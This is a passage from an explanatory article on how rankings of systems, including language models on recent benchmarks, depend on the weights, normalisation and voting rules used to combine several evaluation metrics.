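| Any weights | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 6, 2, −5 | depends |
| At least 0.2 on each metric | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3.0, 1.4, −1.4 | depends |
| Metric 1 matters most and metric 3 least | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 6, 4, 1 | A |
| Metric 3 matters most | (0, 0, 1), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −5, 0.5, −1.5, 1 | depends |

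There is a shortcut for the third row, where people agree on the order of importance but not on the exact weights. The corners put all the weight on the top metric, then half on each of the top two, then a third on each of the top three, and so on. A's lead at each corner is the sum of the differences on the metrics included so far, divided by the number of those metrics. Dividing doesn't change the sign, so you can add up the differences in order of importance and check whether every running sum is positive. Here the running sums are 6, 8 and 3, so A wins under any weights that follow this order. If the order is metric 3, metric 1, metric 2, the sums are −5, 1 and 3, and B wins when metric 3 has enough of the weight.

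In this example, A wins whenever metric 1 has at least as much weight as metric 3, because its 6-point gain on metric 1 then outweighs its 5-point loss on metric 3. Stating this condition is often more useful to a reader than a table of results at the corners.

If each weight has its own lower and upper limit, the range can have a great many corners, but you can easily find A's worst case without listing them. You start with every weight at its lower limit, then give the remaining weight to the metric on which A does worst relative to B, up to that metric's upper limit, then to the next worst, until the weights sum to 1. If A still leads with these weights, it leads throughout the range.

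The check also works for the harmonic mean, using 1/B − 1/A instead of A − B for each metric, and for the geometric mean, using log A − log B. It doesn't work when either mean is computed for each test case and then averaged, as in the mean F1 over many queries. The averaged score isn't linear in the weights, even after taking reciprocals or logarithms, so the evaluator has to recompute it at many closely spaced weightings.

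### How far the weights can move

When the answer depends on the weights, a reader will want to know how big a change it takes to reverse the result. In the example, the nearest tie to equal weights is at about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.43. To find it, subtract the average difference, 1, from each of the three differences, which gives 5, 1 and −6. The lead falls fastest when weight moves against these numbers. The squares of the three numbers sum to 62, so the tie is at

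(⅓ − 5/62, ⅓ − 1/62, ⅓ + 6/62) = (0.253, 0.317, 0.430)

Moving just under 10 percentage points of weight to metric 3 therefore erases A's lead. This is the nearest tie in straight-line distance. If distance means the total weight moved, the nearest tie comes from moving 9.1 points from metric 1 to metric 3.

Economists developed such tests for indexes that rank countries by a weighted average, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In 2011 Iñaki Permanyer proposed measuring how far an index's weights can move from their official values before countries change places. James Foster, Mark McGillivray and Suman Seth used a measure that is easy to compute by hand. Suppose critics may reassign a share r of the total weight however they like, while the rest stays at the original weights. If A leads by L at the original weights and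 its largest loss on any metric is D, the critics' best move is to put their whole share on that metric. A's lead is then (1 − r)L − rD, which stays positive as long as

r < L / (L + D)

In the example, this limit is 1 / (1 + 5) = 1/6, so A stays ahead as long as the critics control less than a sixth of the weight. Foster and his co-authors applied the method to the Human Development Index and found that some countries keep their order under all weights, but the order of others is easily reversed.

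You can also compute the share of all weightings under which each system wins. In the example, B wins in a triangle at the corner for metric 3. That triangle takes up 5/11 of one side of the full triangle and 5/7 of another, so its area is 25/77 of the total, or about 32.5%. A therefore wins under about 67.5% of all weightings.

This share is the main result of stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Risto Lahdelma, Pekka Salminen and their colleagues developed SMAA in the 1990s for public decisions in which the people involved can't or won't state their weights. An early application compared development plans for a cargo harbour in Helsinki. SMAA also gives the average of the weightings under which each option wins. In the example, this average is (0.42, 0.38, 0.20) for A and (0.15, 0.24, 0.61) for B, so B suits people who put most of the weight on metric 3.

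The share of weightings that favor A treats every weighting as equally likely, so it isn't the probability that A is better for a particular user. If each weight must be at least 0.2, A's share rises from 67.5% to 84%, although the systems haven't changed. The problem grows with the number of metrics. With nine metrics, only about 3.5% of all possible weightings give any one metric more than half the weight. A system could therefore win under nearly all weightings and still be the wrong choice for someone who cares mainly about one metric.

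### What benchmark papers check

Several papers from 2026 test how much their rankings depend on the weights. Most recompute the ranking under a few alternative weightings and report the rank correlation with the original.

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that required looking up data with software tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine metrics, which cover the choice of tools, efficiency, reasoning and the final answer. Cao and colleagues dropped each metric in turn, and Kendall's τ between the new and original rankings was never below 0.974. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so a τ of 0.974 means exactly one pair changed places. The top three stayed the same throughout, but the models in fifth and sixth place swapped when the step efficiency metric was dropped.

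This shows that the ranking doesn't rest on any one metric. But dropping one of nine equally weighted metrics raises the weight on each of the others only from 11.1% to 12.5%. It doesn't test what happens if a user cares much more about one metric than the rest. Since Cao and colleagues publish all nine results for every model, anyone can work this out. The table gives the leads for five pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column is the limit on r from the formula above:

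| Model ranked higher | Model ranked lower | Lead at equal weights | Largest loss on one metric | Share of weight critics would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.037 | none | no share is enough |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.070 (pass rate) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.087 (step efficiency) | 13% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.004 | 0.044 (pass rate) | 8% |
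| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.376 | 0.074 (step efficiency) | 84% |

Opus has a smaller lead over Sonnet than over GPT-5.4, but only its lead over Sonnet holds under every weighting, because Opus ties Sonnet on pass rate and is better on the other eight metrics.

Pass rate measures whether the final answer is factually correct. Many users would consider it the most important metric, and GPT-5.4 scores best on it. If the other eight metrics share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.4 overtakes Sonnet when pass rate has about 25% of the weight, and Opus at about 48%. An analyst who only wants the right figure has good reason to choose GPT-5.4, though one who checks every step of the reasoning might still prefer Opus.

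The last row shows why the range of weights should be realistic. Qwen-3.5-9B came last overall, but it has perfect scores for step efficiency and for avoiding duplicate tool calls because it calls very few tools. It therefore beats Opus if efficiency has nearly all the weight. The range should exclude such weights, because a financial assistant that works quickly but gets the answers wrong isn't useful.

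### When the check misses the claim

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Bankers wrote the grading criteria, usually more than 100 per task, and gave each a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10. Lau and colleagues recomputed the ranking with three other sets of values for these four weights. They also tripled the weight on each of six categories of criteria, one at a time.

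GPT-5.4 came first in all nine checks, and τ was never below 0.944, which for nine models means that at most one pair swapped places. That pair was always third and fourth place, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2%. They swapped in five of the nine checks, once when all criteria had equal weight and once each when Lau and colleagues tripled the weight on presentation, instruction following, transparency, or risk and compliance. The overall ranking is stable, but the checks give little support for ranking Gemini third rather than fourth.

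Opus has the best results for presentation and for risk and compliance, so it would overtake GPT-5.4 for first place if one of those categories had enough weight. Tripling the weight of either category wasn't enough, so these checks don't show how much weight it would take.

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (ESFP), measured whether eight models change how they answer when asked for their own view and not for expert opinion. The combined score has three weighted metrics:

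- δAR, with a weight of 0.2, measures the change in how often the model attributes views to itself, with phrases such as "I think".
- δSCD, with a weight of 0.5, measures the change in the share of sentences that express the model's own position.
- PSI, with a weight of 0.3, measures how much the content of the answer changes between two phrasings.

The sum is then multiplied by a bonus for taking a consistent position. The bonus doesn't depend on the weights, so the corner check still works once each metric has been multiplied by it:

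| | δAR | δSCD | PSI | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.038 | 0.557 | 1.064 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.067 | 0.589 | 0.912 | 0.781 |
| DeepSeek's lead | −0.029 | −0.032 | 0.152 | 0.024 |

DeepSeek ranks first only because of PSI. Gemma overtakes it when the weight on PSI falls below about 0.17, almost regardless of how the remaining weight is split between the other two metrics. Liu and Ren tried four other sets of weights, and DeepSeek came first under all of them, but every set gave PSI a weight of at least 0.20. They did find that Gemma ranks first on δAR alone and on δSCD alone, and concluded that the order of the top three is an artefact of the weights.

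Liu and Ren also list PSI among the benchmark's design flaws, because it compares a different pair of phrasings from the other two metrics. They recommend recalculating it or reporting it separately. Without PSI, and with the other weights in the same ratio, Gemma comes first and DeepSeek third.

Their broader findings are more secure. The same four models took the top four places under every rule that combined the metrics, and the same two came last. Ranking by PSI alone would move the seventh-placed model to second, but given the flaw, that is weak evidence against these findings.

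A small change in weights can also reorder the top of a ranking when two entries have opposite strengths. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models (32.6% of the weight), how much room for improvement they leave (35.7%) and how widely developers use them (31.6%). SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, ranks third with a score of 0.5857, and BrowseComp, a test of web search, ranks fourth with 0.5845. With equal weights, BrowseComp would rank above SimpleQA, because SimpleQA's advantage in room for improvement is slightly smaller than its disadvantage in use.

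Zhu and colleagues varied a threshold in the first metric and report that the resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.958 with the original, and that nine or ten of the top ten benchmarks stayed in the top ten. This count is a good addition to the correlation, but it doesn't show whether benchmarks swapped places within the top ten.

### A high correlation can hide large changes

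An overall correlation between rankings gives little evidence about a particular comparison. For example, *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores the digital and linguistic resources available for 8,168 languages from 0 to 100, combining six metrics that cover text collections, language models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts. Massoud and Ahmadi recomputed the ranking 1,000 times, each time multiplying every weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Spearman's ρ with the original ranking averaged 0.989 over the 4,559 languages with a score above zero.

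They also tested several fixed changes:

| Weights | ρ with the original ranking | Languages that stayed in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.959 | 17 |
| Without language models | 0.892 | 20 |
| Without benchmarks | 0.999 | 15 |

Leaving out benchmarks gave the highest correlation of the three but changed the top 20 the most. Only 210 languages appear in any of the benchmarks, so removing that metric makes a large difference to languages at the top but little difference to the thousands that appear in none. Leaving out language models moved many lower-ranked languages but none of the top 20.

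The correlation also varies within the ranking. Under equal weights, ρ is 0.931 among languages that originally scored between 20 and 50, but only 0.220 among the 518 that scored between 10 and 20, so little of the original order remains in that lower band. This is probably because equal weights raise the combined share of grammars and dictionaries from 17% to 33%. A language with no other resources can score at most about 17 under the original weights, so the lower band mixes well-documented languages that have no digital resources with languages that have a few. Massoud and Ahmadi advise treating individual ranks below a score of 50 as only indicative.

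A rank correlation includes every pair of systems, and most pairs in a long ranking are far apart and unlikely to swap. If the top two of 100 systems change places and nothing else moves, Kendall's τ is 0.9996. Someone who claims that the new system is the best should test the top pair directly, because the claim is about those two systems.

### Chance and weights together

Even a lead that holds under all reasonable weights may come from a lucky choice of test cases. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

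The bootstrap is a common way to measure this uncertainty. You draw test cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until you have as many as the original set contains. For each case, you keep both systems' results on every metric together. You then recompute A's lead at each corner of the range, and repeat the process several thousand times. At each corner, the value that 95% of the recomputed leads exceed is a lower limit for the true lead.

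The interval should be for the lead itself, not for each system separately. Liu and Ren report intervals of 0.784 to 0.849 for DeepSeek and 0.749 to 0.820 for Gemma, and treat the overlap as a sign of a tie. They may well be right, but overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. Both models answered the same 104 questions, so some of the luck affects both scores and cancels out in the difference.

Suppose that, in the example with differences of 6, 2 and −5, each difference has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent. If users agree that metric 1 matters most and metric 3 least, the results are:

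| Corner | A's lead | Standard error | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 4 | 1.41 | 1.7 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1 | 1.15 | −0.9 |

On these test cases, A wins throughout the range. But at equal weights the lower limit is below zero, so the data don't establish that A would win there on new cases. If the lead stayed at 1 point, bringing the lower limit above zero would take nearly four times as many test cases.

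The standard error changes with the weights, and benchmarks with equal weights don't contribute equally to it. Yang and Chen illustrate this with five versions of one model on two benchmarks, GSM8K (1,319 maths problems) and MMLU (14,042 questions on many subjects). When the two have equal weight, GSM8K contributes about 91% of the sampling variance of the average. The standard error would rise with more weight on GSM8K and fall, up to a point, with more weight on MMLU.

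The bootstrap result also depends on whether the evaluator draws questions or whole subjects. If the claim is about new subjects and not just new questions on the same subjects, the evaluator should draw whole subjects. In the same family of models, drawing MMLU subjects instead of questions raised the typical correlation between two models' scores from 0.46 to about 0.92.

Drawing test cases accounts for only one source of chance. Liu and Ren generated one answer per prompt, so, as they point out, their intervals leave out the variation between repeated answers. Changing the judge can also change the ranking. When Cao and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers, GPT-5.4 moved ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same pair that critics could reverse with 13% of the weight.

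### Claiming an improvement on every metric

A has to pass a separate test at every corner of a range of weights before we can claim that it is better throughout the range. Running several tests doesn't require a stricter threshold for each one here. If the claim is false, A's true lead is zero or negative at one or more corners, so we would make the claim only if A passed the test there by luck. If each test has a 5% error rate, this happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test.

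The same rule applies to a claim that A is better on every metric, because when the weights are unrestricted, each corner of the range puts all the weight on one metric. A's improvement must be significant on every metric, not just on average.

A claim that A is better on at least one metric needs a stricter threshold, because each extra metric gives A another chance to pass a test by luck. With nine independent metrics and no real differences, at least one test at the 5% level will favour A about 37% of the time. A claim based on the most favourable weighting also needs a stricter threshold if the developer chose that weighting after seeing the results.

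If you require every test to pass, you will often miss real improvements. If A is better on three independent metrics and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, all three tests will pass only 51% of the time. With nine metrics, all nine will pass only 13% of the time.

Developers often want to make the more modest claim that the new system is better on one metric and not materially worse on the others. A non-significant loss doesn't support this claim, because a real loss can easily fail to reach significance on a small test set. When Amigó and colleagues counted concordant changes in WePS-1b, for example, they required only that neither metric got significantly worse.

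Medical researchers handle this with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. They set the margin before the study, then test whether the true loss is smaller than it. Suppose a new classifier gains 3 points of recall, with a standard error of 1, and loses 0.5 points of precision, with a standard error of 0.6. The 95% lower limits are a gain of 1.4 points of recall and a loss of 1.5 points of precision. With a margin of 2 points for precision, both tests pass and the data support the claim. With a margin of 1 point, the precision test fails and the data don't support the claim, even though the measured loss was 0.5 points.

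If the developer named recall in advance as the metric that should improve, neither test needs a stricter threshold, because both have to pass. Otherwise, the search for a metric that improved needs its own correction for multiple comparisons.

Choosing a margin also means judging how much one metric is worth in terms of another. If A gains g points on one metric and loses at most the margin, m points, on each of the others, A wins under a weighted arithmetic mean whenever the first metric has more than m / (g + m) of the weight. For example, if A gains 3 points on recall and loses the full margin of 2 points on every other metric, it wins only if recall has more than 40% of the weight. A user who would give recall less weight than that should ask for a smaller margin.

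## Do rescaling, ranks or votes remove the need for weights?

Many evaluators who try to avoid choosing weights still set them implicitly. They average over classes so that every class counts equally, rescale the metrics to a common range, or replace the scores with one vote per metric. Each of these procedures fixes how much one metric counts against another, in a way that readers can easily miss.

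### Two formulas called macro F1

Suppose a classifier gives each object one of several labels, such as positive, negative or neutral. Each class then has its own precision, recall and F1. The macro- and micro-averaging that Van Rijsbergen applied to queries also work for classes. Macro-averaging gives every class the same weight, while micro-averaging gives more weight to common classes. Opitz shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy in this setting.

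Classifiers A and B from the first section tie on F1, but the tie disappears once the 700 negatives are scored as a class too. A has the higher accuracy (0.883 to 0.832) and B has the higher macro recall (0.861 to 0.816). Both scores are weighted averages of the recall on the two classes. Accuracy gives the positives 30% of the weight, because they make up 30% of the test set, and macro recall gives them 50%. B scores higher than A when the positives get more than about 41% of the weight.

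Macro F1 involves a further choice, because researchers use the name for two different formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compare them. One computes F1 for each of the n classes and then averages:

mean of F1 scores = (1/n) × Σ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then computes F1 from the two averages:

F1 of means = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

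A made-up example shows how they can disagree. Two classes have 100 objects each. System X labels 60 objects in each class correctly. System Y puts nearly everything in class 1, so it labels all of class 1 correctly but only 15 objects in class 2.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1: precision, recall, F1 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.54, 1.00, 0.70 |
| Class 2: precision, recall, F1 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.15, 0.26 |
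| Mean of F1 scores | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| F1 of means | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Y has poor precision on one class and poor recall on the other. If the evaluator averages precision and recall over classes before taking the harmonic mean, the perfect recall on class 1 makes up for the low recall on class 2, and the harmonic mean no longer penalises the imbalance between precision and recall within each class.

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of means is never lower than the mean of F1 scores, that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and that the gap can approach 0.5. In their most extreme example, a classifier labels only 200 of 10,200 objects correctly, and its mean F1 is 0.02 while its F1 of means is 0.505. In their simulations of less extreme classifiers, the two formulas differed by up to about two percentage points. They recommend using the mean of F1 scores, or at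 least saying which formula was used.

That is enough to change places in a close competition. Opitz recalculated the results of a 2017 contest in classifying the sentiment of tweets, part of an annual series called SemEval. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall. The table shows four of the top eight, with scores in percent:

| Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | Mean of F1 scores | F1 of means |
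|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 63.8 |

The joint winner beats the fifth-placed system on the F1 of means but loses to it on the mean of F1 scores. The systems in seventh and eighth place also swap order between the two metrics. The fifth-placed system has the highest accuracy of the top eight and performs much more evenly across classes, with a recall of 64% on its weakest class compared with 51% for the joint winner. A user who doesn't know how common each class will be might well prefer the fifth-placed system.

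Organisers usually don't give the formula for their metric or explain why they chose it. Opitz read 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval contests and found that only 24% gave a formula for the metric, while 74% gave no argument for it or only appealed to convention. One team in the 2023 contest reported that while training its system, it had not known that the organisers computed macro F1 from average precision and average recall.

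### Rescaling changes the weights

A metric's influence on a ranking depends on its weight and on how widely the systems' scores on it vary. If every system scores between 80 and 81 on one metric and between 20 and 90 on another, the second will determine almost every comparison, even with equal weights. In 2013, Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli examined six indexes, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that a metric's actual influence was often very different from its stated weight. Correlations between metrics contribute to this difference, so adjusting the weights can't always correct it.

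The usual remedy is normalisation. Min–max normalisation, a common method, subtracts the lowest result on each metric and divides by the range, so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. If a metric has weight w and range r, each original point on it then adds w/r to the combined score. The range therefore affects how much a point on one metric counts relative to a point on another, and it depends on which systems are compared.

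In the following made-up example, both metrics have a weight of 0.5:

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Score without W | Score with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Y | 80 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Z | 70 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| W | 50 | 50 | not included | 0.00 |

X beats Y until W joins the comparison. W is no better than any other system on either metric, but it widens the range of metric 1 from 20 points to 40, so each point on that metric adds half as much to the score. X's 10-point lead on metric 1 now adds 0.125 to its score relative to Y, down from 0.25, while Y's 8-point lead on metric 2 still adds 0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range has the same drawback. An evaluator can prevent such reversals by fixing the endpoints of each scale in advance, but must then decide how many points on one metric should equal the full range of another.

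Skipping normalisation can be worse. The 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge tested AI agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. There were two tracks, one for planning the work and one for carrying it out. According to Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, the organisers combined three metrics on each track and then combined the tracks:

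track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The public and hidden scores, from two sets of 11 test scenarios, ran from 0 to 100. The semantic matching score, t-match, ran from 0 to 1. It had a stated weight of 10% but added at most 0.05 points to a track score. The team Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.775. Patel and colleagues recalculated the result with small changes to the formula:

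| Formula | Winner | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.227 |
| Without t-match | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.230 |
| With t-match on a scale of 0 to 100 | WaterLevel | 0.126 |
| With equal weights for the two tracks | WaterLevel | 0.398 |

The crossover weight for execution is about 0.56, so the winner changes if the organisers lower the execution weight from 0.6 to 0.55. Putting t-match on the same scale as the other metrics also swaps third and fourth place, which were 0.001 points apart.

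Patel and colleagues also tried 80 combinations of two settings, the weight on execution (from 0 to 1) and a multiplier for t-match (from 1 to 100). The official winner came first in only 44% of them. Kendall's τ with the official ranking averaged 0.61, so about 11 of the 55 pairs among the 11 teams were in the opposite order. The multiplier, which nobody had intended as a weight, changed the ranking more than the weight on execution did.

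The 44% figure probably makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because some of the 80 combinations ignore a whole track. The changes in the table are much easier to defend. Chance is at least as serious a problem, since solving one more hidden planning scenario would have added about 1.1 points to a team's final score, nearly five times the winner's lead.

The public planning score had the opposite problem. It had 24% of the total weight (0.4 × 0.6), but four teams tied for the top score of 72.73, so it had no influence on the order of those four. Rescaling it would not have changed this.

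### Counting places and votes

Ranks avoid the problem of scale, because multiplying a metric by 100 doesn't change the order of the systems. When a benchmark covers several tasks, the score on each task can play the role of a metric. Three methods are common:

- The Borda count adds up a system's ranks over all metrics, and the lowest total wins.
- The mean win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins, averaged over all opponents and metrics. It gives the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties.
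- Under pairwise majority, one system beats another if more metrics rank it higher.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, illustrate the case for ranks with three systems and six tasks. Lower scores are better here:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
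| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

Summing the scores puts A first and C last, while summing the ranks gives the reverse order. Task 3 causes the difference because its scores are the largest. Without it, summing the scores would also put C first.

Colombo and colleagues wanted to find the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the separate rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. Computing it can take far too long when there are many systems, so they approximated it with the Borda count. In a simulation with 20 tasks, they reversed the underlying order of the systems on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks, depending on how much the systems differed, was enough to ruin the ranking by average score. A version of the Borda count that ranked systems on each test case, then combined those rankings within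 and across tasks, withstood about ten reversals.

On real benchmarks the difference was smaller. For 105 systems on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the rankings by average score and by Borda count had a τ of 0.92 and the same winner. On XTREME, which tests systems in many languages, τ was 0.82, and the third-best system by average score came sixth by Borda count. When Colombo and colleagues dropped tasks at random, the Borda rankings changed less than the rankings by average score.

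The simulation treats a task whose ranking differs from the others as corrupted, so a good method is one that ignores it. In practice, that task may be the one that matters most to the user. A safety test that ranks systems differently from nine tests of general ability is working as intended, but it gets only one of the ten votes in a Borda count.

Ranks also set an exchange rate between metrics, which depends on the other systems. If ten systems have accuracies between 80% and 81%, gaining one point can move a system up nine places, but if the systems are five points apart, the same gain doesn't change its rank. A metric on which systems score close together can therefore have much more influence in a Borda count than in an average of scores.

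Choosing which metrics to include also sets weights. Gordienko and colleagues test voting on six metrics. Four check, in slightly different ways, whether an answer matches the correct one, and two measure efficiency. If each metric gets one vote, accuracy gets two-thirds of the votes before anyone has discussed how much it matters.

An evaluator can give a metric more votes by repeating its ranking, as Gordienko and colleagues point out. With three metrics and majority voting, however, this cannot make accuracy count only somewhat more than speed. As long as each metric has less than half the votes, any two outvote the third, so changing the weights makes no difference. Once a metric has more than half, it alone decides every comparison except those where it has a tie.

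There is also no single obvious way to vote. Vote'n'Rank, a framework that Mark Rofin and colleagues introduced in 2022, offers eight procedures for combining rankings, so an evaluator who uses it to avoid choosing weights still has to choose a procedure.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule can have a short list of desirable properties all at once. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. For metrics, the properties are:

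- Whatever the separate rankings look like, the rule combines them into a complete and consistent ranking.
- If every metric ranks one system above another, the final ranking does too.
- The order of two systems in the final ranking depends only on how each metric orders those two, not on where it places any others.
- No single metric decides every comparison.

If there are at least three systems and at least three metrics, no rule based only on ranks has all four properties. Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem with nine tasks and three models, called K, L and M here. They then add a fourth model, N, without changing the order of the first three on any task:

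| Number of tasks | Order of K, L and M | Order after adding N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | K, L, M | K, L, N, M |
| 3 | L, M, K | L, N, M, K |
| 2 | M, K, L | M, K, L, N |

Before N joins, K and L have 10 wins each and M has 7, so K and L tie on mean win rate. N is worse than L on all nine tasks and worse than K on six, so adding N brings L to 19 wins and K to 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for K, which doesn't affect the order). A developer could exploit this effect by submitting a slightly weaker copy of its own model.

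Pairwise majority avoids this weakness because it compares two models at a time. But in the same example, K beats L by 6 tasks to 3, L beats M by 7 to 2, and M beats K by 5 to 4, so the results form a cycle and give no ranking.

The theorem does not apply to a weighted average of scores on fixed scales, which always gives a consistent ranking and orders any two systems by their own results alone. It can do this because it uses information that ranks don't contain, namely how many points on one metric are worth a point on another. Specifying this means choosing the weights that voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

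### Why varied benchmarks have unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that problems can occur, but not how often. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree in their rankings of the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for no agreement. Sensitivity is the most that Zhang and Hardt could alter the final ranking by making changes that should be irrelevant.

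For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's expected score on the task towards the level of guessing, so the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. Shrinking the gaps to a tenth affects the final ranking exactly as cutting the task's weight to a tenth would. The experiment therefore tests how much the ranking depends on the weights.

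| Benchmark | Diversity | Largest share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (top 100 models) | 0.82 | 54% |

SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96, as expected, because the weights matter more when the tasks disagree more. Adding new kinds of task to get a fuller picture of the models also makes the overall ranking depend more on the weights.

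The sensitivity figures are for the worst case. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging combination and let the random answers replace 99% or more of a task's correct ones. When they kept at least half of the correct answers on every task, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. That is still a lot for a ranking whose users mostly look at the top, but it reflects a much more plausible disagreement about weights.

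For 11 benchmarks that use the mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models and then added weaker ones. In more than half of these benchmarks, they could move a top model by at least half the length of the list. But seven of the benchmarks compare only 26 image generators, so the top fifth contains five models and half the length of the list is two places. The correlation with diversity was also lower, at 0.61. Social Foundations of Computation's software package *BenchBench* (2024) lets evaluators measure diversity and sensitivity for their own benchmarks.

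### When the votes fit together

Gordienko and colleagues ask whether real metrics produce the combinations of rankings that cause trouble in Arrow's theorem. They use results on the 57 subjects of MMLU from HELM, a suite that records several metrics for each language model.

They begin with evidence that the problems are real. In formal logic, for example, the three metrics order three models as follows:

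| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time per answer | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three of six metrics produced a circle among any three models, so the result shows that circles are easy to find but doesn't show that most comparisons end in one.

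They ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then tested the effect of adding one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Opus's rank on time by one place and didn't change GPT-3.5's.

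Gordienko and colleagues then look for conditions under which majority voting works. The best known is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line such that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if the models are arranged by size, the smallest may rank highest on speed and a fairly large one highest on accuracy.

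On questions about human ageing, they compare three OpenAI models:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and answers. Each metric ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked if the models stand in the order shown. Accuracy is highest in the top row and falls with each row below it, the bottom row has the shortest time, and the middle row has the shortest answers. With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last. GPT-4-0613 is never last here, but in the formal logic example each model is last once.

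If the number of metrics is odd, majority voting on single-peaked rankings always gives a consistent order, because the median metric's top model beats every other model. The median metric and every metric whose top model is further right rank that model above any model to its left, and together these metrics are a majority. The same argument applies to models on its right. In the example, GPT-4-0613 comes first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 last.

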